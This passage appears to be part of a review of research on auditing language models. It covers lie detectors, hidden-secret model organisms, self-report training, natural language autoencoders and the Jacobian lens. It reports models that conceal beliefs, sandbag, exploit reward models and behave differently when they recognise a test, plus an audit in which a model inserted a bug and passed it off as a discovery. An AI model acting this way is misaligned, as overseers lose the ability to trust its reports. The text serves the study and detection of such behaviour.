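Neither the word nor the gender appears explicitly in the training data, so each model has to infer its secret. To check that the model with the secret word had inferred it, the researchers asked it to hint at any word, and it usually chose the secret one. They then gave a smaller model, the auditor, a conversation with the secret-keeper and asked it to guess the secret, with or without information from the secret-keeper's internals.

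One source of that information was the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, as if the computation ended there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In some cases, the model denied knowing the user's gender while the list contained tokens related to women.

The other main source was the features that sparse autoencoders find in a hidden state. Many features are active on almost any text, so the researchers ranked them by

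score = (average activity on the chosen tokens) × log(1 / share of all tokens that activate the feature)

Suppose one feature has an average activity of 10 but is active on half of all tokens. Its score is 10 × 0.69, or 6.9. Another has an average activity of only 2 but is active on one token in 10,000, so it scores 2 × 9.2, or 18.4, and ranks higher. The auditor received either a description of each top feature or the tokens closest to it. Tokens generally helped more. (Natural language autoencoders, which the next section covers, produce sentences instead.)

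In ordinary conversations, both sources made the auditor's guesses more accurate in most cases. The same readings from the model before fine-tuning did not help, except with the encoded instruction, which Llama could already partly decode. The signal therefore came mostly from the secret rather than the conversation's topic.

Black-box methods, which use only the model's input and output text, did best when the conversation asked about the secret directly. The most successful ones changed how the conversation was set up, and they helped the auditor find the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Internal readings also helped with those two secrets, but less. No method worked well on the secret word.

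An earlier version of the paper ranked internal methods first for the secret word. In that version, the fine-tuning data for the word and the gender contained no unrelated conversations, and the secret left unrealistically strong traces in the activations. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat, the internal methods' advantage disappeared. Other results from narrowly fine-tuned model organisms could be inflated for the same reason.

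Cywiński and colleagues suggest that internal methods do poorly on direct questions because a model can refuse to discuss its secret without using it. If the word "gold" plays no part in computing the refusal, the hidden states may not contain it. Auditors may therefore learn more from a task that requires the secret than from a direct question. The researchers also concede that a person might have uncovered these secrets by talking to the model for longer, so their results don't show that internal methods are necessary.

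### How to show that a model believes otherwise

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. It focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will conclude, whereas an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden could be doing either, and one test is whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

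Researchers can vary a model's situation in the same way, but the results may be hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that processes loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned this to get past the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording.

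Prompts that tell a model to deceive cause two further problems. The model may treat the request as fiction, with no one to mislead. The prompt may also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer could be sincere.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms. For most families, they found little evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The models' creators had often checked only that the behaviour appeared, which was enough for their own purposes. One group wrote that its underperforming models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose). The evidence was strongest for the models that conceal the user's gender, but the one trained to treat users as female still assumed a man 23% of the time on new questions.

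Asking a model about its secrets isn't a reliable check either. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis for many of these organisms, answered four of 22 questions by confessing to hidden goals it had never been given. On another set of questions, it falsely admitted to specific hidden behaviours 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. A confession from an organism built on Llama may therefore be weak evidence that it was trained to hide something.

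Even the factual labels can be wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked a test in which a model counts as lying if it answers a question correctly in a harmless setting but incorrectly in a harmful one. An automated checker disputed the answer the test treated as correct in 34% of the cases labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled honest, so some of the "lies" may have been correct answers.

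A more basic difficulty is that proving what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can test a detector only on lies they can already expose, which excludes the lies that are hardest to detect. The detector's score may therefore be too high.

### Four lie detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector adds useful evidence to an audit, even if it responds to something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that it supports confident claims about what a model believes, for example that the model has at most a 5% chance of believing it has a certain goal. Their June 2026 study tested both prompted and trained lies.

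The test for prompted lies used trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Each question was asked again twice, once with one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty and once with one of 64 prompts encouraging lies for reasons such as pressure or role-play. This gave about 5,000 examples for testing 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

To study trained lies, the researchers made 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Two kinds conceal a belief about the user's gender. The others fabricate citations, avoid helping with things that harm animals, promote themselves, flatter users who seem to work at Anthropic, or deliberately do badly at maths in English. To train each one, they wrote instructions for the behaviour, collected answers from a model following them, and had another model edit the answers. They then fine-tuned the original model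 on the edited answers without the instructions.

The researchers trained the organisms to reason openly about their secret but to deny it in the final answer. One organism noted in its reasoning that the user was female, then translated "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine form. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers discarded test conversations whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief.

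Because the training data included written reasoning, the models might only have learned to recite that reasoning. The researchers therefore tested the gender and maths organisms on unfamiliar tasks where the belief would matter. The gender organisms assumed the trained gender in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new problems, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. This is better evidence of belief than there was for most earlier organisms, although it depends partly on the written reasoning being faithful.

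The four detectors use different information:

- The reasoning judge is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the written reasoning but not any instruction to lie.
- The Apollo probe reads hidden states while the model gives its answer. It learned from factual statements paired with prompts that encouraged honesty or deception.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the hidden state when the model answers "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question about whether it lied. Its training examples include both confessions and denials, so it can't rely on the answer alone.
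- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie and uses the output margins.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures for the prompted and trained lies below are medians, and the prompted ones come from the same Qwen models before fine-tuning:

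| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The reasoning judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the test included only lies that a reader could recognise from the reasoning. The judge also needs reasoning to read. On prompted lies, it scored at least 0.95 for the two Qwen models but only 0.52 to 0.60 for Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning separately.

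Cooney and colleagues conclude that, of the other three detectors, the Did-You-Lie probe kept the most signal. It did have the highest balanced accuracy of the three, but it and the Apollo probe have the same AUROC on trained lies, so they ranked lies above honest answers equally well. Their balanced accuracy differs because of the cutoff, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. This evidently suited the Apollo probe badly. For example, a detector that catches 5% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52. A better cutoff would help, but choosing one requires verified lies of the same kind.

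The probes also seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers instructed an ordinary Qwen model to conceal the user's gender, the Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, which is chance level, so it missed this sort of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its lower score on the trained version probably comes from the fine-tuning, which may have changed or weakened the model's representation of its own dishonesty.

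On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. Even so, the best detector that didn't read the reasoning reached only 0.91 on GLM-5.1, one of the most capable models tested. The study doesn't show whether trained lies also become easier to detect as models improve.

The study also corrects an influential earlier result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that the original Apollo probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code. A reply's score is the average across its tokens, but the code set the cutoff from individual token scores. With a cutoff based on whole replies, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%, which is still well above chance.

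The researchers consider the strong hope "well out of reach for current methods" and the weak hope plausible. That seems right, and the test may have been easy, since nobody trained the organisms to evade the detectors. A probe may stop working if developers train a model against it, although *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a lie detector can also make a model more honest.

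### Detecting lies by checking facts

A competition in July 2026 tested lie detectors on three families of models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a research group that entered it, reports these average AUROCs on the competition's validation data:

| Method | Uses the model's internals | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie probe (baseline) | Yes | 0.565 |
| Probe averaged over tokens (baseline) | Yes | 0.644 |
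| Judge model (baseline) | No | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI's judge method | No | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI's judge method with internal signals | Yes | 0.945 |

Internal signals therefore added about 0.02. Another team overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scoring roughly 0.95 with its black-box method and 0.97 with its method that had access to internals. EleutherAI later ran five of its own probes on a broader set of tests. Each did very well on some kinds of lie but ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one other kind.

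The judge's success is less relevant to hidden beliefs than it appears. EleutherAI's method has a small model answer the same question, list the claims in the suspect model's reply and check them. This works for a claim such as "Somalia is a kind of pasta", because any similar model can identify it as false.

EleutherAI used 120 trivia questions to test whether judge models could tell when a suspect model falsely denied knowing an answer. The suspect, Gemma 3 27B, had answered half of the questions correctly five times out of five and the other half wrongly every time. The researchers paired every question with the same reply, in which the suspect says it doesn't know the answer, so the wording gave no clue. Three judges still separated false denials from honest ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether one of the judges could answer the question itself was an even better predictor, with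 an AUROC of about 0.82. The judge seems to use its own knowledge as a guide to what the suspect knows. That wouldn't help with a secret that only the suspect has, such as a goal it acquired in training.

### Training a model to disclose

Developers can also train a model to reveal a secret instead of reading it from hidden states. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) call their version self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In all 770 examples, a follow-up question asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. GPT-4.1 trained on these examples learned to admit factual errors, and the researchers tested whether it would also admit to a hidden objective.

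In one test, the model worked as a tutor under secret instructions to obtain the user's email address. In another, it booked travel and had to choose a particular airline even when its flights cost far more. The instructions also required it to keep the objective confidential. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden objective, so its F1 score was 0 (the maximum is 1). After the fine-tuning, the average F1 was 0.98, with false confessions in at most 1% of cases. When asked more open questions, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

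The transfer from 770 simple examples is impressively broad, but the hidden objective was written in the prompt, so the model only had to report text it could still read. Li and colleagues note that the model confessed to what it had been told to do whether or not it had done it. A goal learned in training leaves no such text. Half the examples also contain a wrong answer, so the method teaches the deployed model to give some wrong answers.

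Results are much weaker when a model has to recognise its own lies across varied situations. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On new kinds, it was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned.

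One possible reason is that the model lacks information about why it gave an answer. In one setting, examples in the prompt marked the correct option with a star. The model then chose a starred wrong answer and justified it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the computation that writes the explanation may have no information about the star's influence, in which case the model isn't concealing anything. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

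Dietz and colleagues keep disclosure separate from the model's normal behaviour. In split personality training, they teach an "honest persona" using a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The adapter stays off while the model answers a user. The researchers then switch it on and ask the model to review its answer. The user never sees this review. This separation lets them make the reviewer as cautious as they like without affecting ordinary answers.

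Most of the work goes into writing training reviews that an outsider couldn't have written. An external model gives the target model a task under two prompts, one neutral and one that encourages misbehaviour, such as a request to avoid upsetting the author of a weak essay. The external model then compares the two answers and writes a review from the target model's point of view. This process produced more than 28,000 reviews, covering 11 kinds of problem across six models.

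They tested the method on the reward-exploiting organism from the first section, a version of Llama 3.3 70B. The flaws it exploits are fictional, such as a preference for answers that mention a country's population.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism without the persona | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
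| Organism with the persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Same, with the answer's original hidden states | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

Ordinary Llama is the more informative comparison because it received the same answers but had never learned about the fictional flaws. The improvement from 72% to 96% is good evidence that the organism has information an outside reader lacks. The organism's reviews often named the specific flaw it had exploited, and a version trained without examples related to reward exploitation did equally well.

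It is less clear whether the persona reads the hidden states that produced the answer. In the most accurate version, the adapter is on while the model rereads the whole conversation, which changes those states. The version that kept them intact was less accurate, although it also gave the adapter less opportunity to learn what to look for. Much of the persona's advantage may come from what training stored in the organism's weights. The persona often listed the flaws when asked to describe itself in an empty conversation, where it had no earlier answer to inspect.

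Dietz and colleagues also compared the method with linear probes on Qwen3-14B. The persona was right 93.9% of the time on the kinds of problem used in training, compared with 88.2% for the probes, and 90.6% of the time on new kinds, compared with 81.0%. It did badly on fabricated statistics unless its training had included them. The researchers suspect that a model can make up a number without representing it as false, which would leave the persona with nothing to disclose.

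## Can activations be translated into words?

A probe detects only what its trainers chose to look for. An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding a user's gender can train a probe for gender, but unexplained behaviour doesn't show an auditor what to probe for. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, nobody had a reason to train a probe for "this user's first language is really Russian". Several newer methods turn activations into words, so auditors can find things they didn't think to look for.

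An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers whatever questions an auditor asks about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models on many varied questions with known answers, then tested them on fine-tuned models whose activations were not in the training data.

The auditor still has to think of a question, and the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that rewording the question moved their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about a memorable brand name. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that even correct answers are hard to interpret,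 because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could.

### From an activation to text and back

The main proposal of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which needs no question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ, and researchers report the result as

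share of variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share explained is 0.70.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce descriptions that lead to close reconstructions. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and some early runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be tracking at the point where a text breaks off. After this training alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the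 variance, and reinforcement learning raised that to between 60% and 80%.

The two copies could still have developed a private code. To test for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the style of the descriptions comes from the summaries, so a description that reads like a train of thought isn't evidence that the activation contains one.

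### What the descriptions reveal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five kinds of information they could establish independently, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for three Claude models, though sometimes only a little (from 83% to 86% on one test for Opus 4.6). A model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions became more informative but don't show that they reveal anything hidden.

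Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a more demanding test. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language, and gave it either the document or NLA descriptions of a few activations taken from the document. It guessed more accurately from the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The model therefore seems to hold information about writers that it can't use well when asked directly. Some of the gain may come from the verbaliser, which had learned from a stronger model's summaries which features are worth mentioning.

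Researchers can also edit a description to test whether it reflects something the model uses. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to complete the rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time.

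The Russian reply shows how an NLA can help researchers form a hypothesis. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the user had even mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was changed to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

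### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, it declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

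To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript into descriptions, and counted the transcript as test-aware if a grading model flagged any of them. More than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for real conversations.

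Nobody can observe directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as it should:

- It was generally higher on evaluations than in real use. Two of 50 real coding sessions also counted as test-aware, but both were about designing evaluations.
- It rose on all six evaluations tested when the researchers added a direction associated with being tested to the hidden states, and fell when they subtracted it.
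- It fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations that they rewrote to look more realistic, though several of the changes were within the noise.

The second check shows that the NLA can detect this direction, but it doesn't show how strongly the direction is present without intervention. The other two checks changed the text as well as any belief the model had about it. Some of the flagged descriptions mentioned only that a problem matched the SWE-bench format, and a model could recognise a familiar format without representing that someone is testing it now. Together, the checks are good evidence that the measure tracks recognition of test-like material, and somewhat weaker evidence that it tracks a belief about being tested.

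The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers read. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would wrongly flag almost 5% of transcripts if it read 50 descriptions from each. The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because 50 tokens from a long response often missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

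### An audit without the training data

The auditing benchmark used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to get high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training. It had been trained on text describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, and had learned to exploit 47 of them without admitting it. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited these flaws.

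Agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents with other tools, including sparse autoencoders, won less than 3% of the time. The NLA helped agents connect the odd habits to a common cause, but it didn't help them find many more of those habits.

Most audits still failed, and an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. When agents could search the pretraining data, they soon found the documents about the invented flaws, and the NLA added nothing. The researchers had built the verbaliser from the misaligned model, so its weights contained the same invented facts. Some of the revealing descriptions may have come from those weights rather than from the activation, much as the honest persona in the last section could list flaws in an empty conversation. This may not matter for an audit, since either source exposes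 the secret, but it weakens the claim that the activation contained it.

### Can a fluent description be wrong?

NLA descriptions often contain false details. One description for the carrot rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about specific details, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

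The training objective helps explain why. Suppose a reconstructor has to tell apart two activations, one produced by a text about a Korean king and the other by a text about French cooking. A description that names the wrong king still identifies the right activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows that a text is enough to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation faithfully.

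*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared true and false accounts of activations, using 40 conversations. The true account of an activation scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, the true account scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

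One possible check is to remove a claim from the description and measure how much the reconstruction changes. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' data, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users nevertheless rely mainly on the reconstruction score, which doesn't show which claims in a description are true.

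Changes to training can reduce the errors. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the verbaliser against the whole range of activations compatible with a description instead of a single one, which slowed the growth of invented claims in three families of models. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Descriptions became considerably more accurate, but using these rewards throughout training made them vague. The judging model could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, and it ignored claims about the model's inner state, which are often what an auditor cares about most.

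Training for longer doesn't solve the problem either. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, reconstruction kept improving with more training, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a maths answer. Details like these can help an auditor even if they do little to improve reconstruction.

Descriptions are also poor at identifying causes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether activation-reading tools help predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools beat a predictor that saw only the transcript, even after an AI agent had spent a night tuning them. The NLA text included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. In the Russian case, too, the descriptions supplied a theme, but the researchers had to work out the cause and confirm it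 elsewhere.

### Reading the words a model is poised to produce

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, is simpler and takes less compute than methods that translate activations into sentences. It lists the words that an activation tends to make a model produce, either immediately or later. The logit lens, mentioned in the last section, gives a similar list but works badly in early layers, because later layers change how the hidden state encodes information.

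The Jacobian lens estimates that change. Researchers calculate how a tiny change to a hidden state would alter the final hidden states at the same token and all later ones. For one prompt, the result is a table of effects called a Jacobian. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix, J, for each layer. Then

word scores = W × normalise(J × h)

where h is the hidden state and W is the model's final matrix. The averaging removes effects that belong to a single prompt and keeps a general tendency to produce a word.

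Suppose a middle-layer hidden state is (3, 0), and the final matrix uses the first number as the score for "tree" and the second as the score for "spider". The logit lens would output "tree". But if later layers usually swap the two numbers, multiplying by J first gives (0, 3), and the output is "spider".

*J-Space* (2026), an outside commentary, tested both lenses on the small open model Gemma 3 4B with a prompt about "the animal that spins webs". The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This is only one example, but it indicates that the method isn't specific to Claude.

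The lens covers only a small part of a model's activity. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mainly predict the next token. In the layers between, about 25 word directions are typically active at once, and they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues call the part they account for the J-space. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache object that 25 words may overstate the number of separate ideas, since several can describe the same thing. In a later test with lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the lens at any one point.

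### Silent steps in reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the hidden state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

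Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that the concept is a separate step, and that the "spider" direction doesn't just contain some of the direction for "8". On the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens for Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers.

Replacing one concept with another inside the model, such as France with China, does not reliably change the model's answers to questions about the original concept. Across 16 kinds of question, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. *J-Space* treats these results as meaningful evidence that different computations reuse the same representation, but not that the representation fully determines the answer.

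### Information a model uses but cannot report

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states. The effect depended on the task:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Writes Spanish | Writes Spanish |
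| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The model must still have had information that the text was in Spanish, or it couldn't have continued the passage. Its report came from a different representation, which the researchers had changed.

In another task, the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length. It broke the lines in the right places, so it must have tracked their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. When they swapped the forties for the sixties, the model answered 65 but still broke lines in the same places.

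The lens predicts reports partly by design, since the researchers built it from effects on output. For a more informative test, they compared two parts of the same representation. They recorded the model's representations of various concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variation, and the remainder. When the model had to name something it was thinking of, swapping the J-space part for another concept's moved the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so only 5% of the time, and never when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.

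A model can therefore use information that it can't report, so leaving that information out of an answer isn't evidence of concealment. Asking about the information can also make it reportable, so a correct answer to a follow-up question doesn't show that the model could have reported it during the original task. A linear probe has an advantage here because it can read the whole hidden state, including the large part that the lens leaves out.

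### Unspoken goals and objections

In an audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a software bug and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" before the model wrote any word related to deception. In another experiment, researchers began Sonnet 4.5's answer with an option it had previously rejected. "BUT" appeared prominently in the lens, though the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

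Model organisms can be compared with a model that lacks the hidden goal. In one model organism trained to please reward models, like the model in the NLA benchmark, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in the comparison model, and the logit lens didn't reveal them.

A second organism was trained on documents about cheating on coding tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its replies, and almost no such words in a clean model. But these words were already common after the training on documents, before the reinforcement learning, so they may reflect the content of the documents rather than an intention to cheat. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes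 the words as evidence of a malicious goal, which goes further than this result supports.

A list of words also leaves out how the words relate to each other. "Fake" appeared both when Opus 4.6 planned to invent a bug and when Opus 4.5 read search results that someone else had fabricated, and a reader can tell who was faking what only from the transcript.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether recognising a test affects behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words from the model's hidden states, the share of runs in which it openly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. This is stronger evidence than the NLA correlations because the researchers changed the representation and observed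 the effect. However, removing "fake" and "simulation" might also impair reasoning unrelated to tests, and the model still declined to blackmail in 93% of runs.

The lens can miss concepts that have no single-token name, such as "prompt injection", though it may show their parts separately. Gurnee and colleagues warn that it may also miss misbehaviour that training has made automatic, because automatic processing can bypass the J-space.

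### Comparing the three methods

| | Activation oracle | NLA | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Activations paired with questions and known answers, plus ordinary text | Unlabelled activations, after initial training on model-written summaries | No training; an average over 1,000 ordinary prompts |
| Output | An answer to a chosen question | A few paragraphs | A ranked list of tokens |
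| Coverage | Whatever the auditor asks about | Whatever helps rebuild the activation, at one layer in the original version | Concepts the model is poised to put into words |
| Known errors | Guesses prompted by the question; answers that change with its wording | Invented details; causes rarely stated | Missing multi-token concepts; no relations between words; some unreadable lists |

The lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer for each hidden state. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried to save computation by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. Averaging hid a secret word that was detectable mainly at the first token of a reply. But when Qwen made up a result because a tool was broken, signs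 of the fabrication appeared throughout the passage, and averaging over it made them easier to detect.
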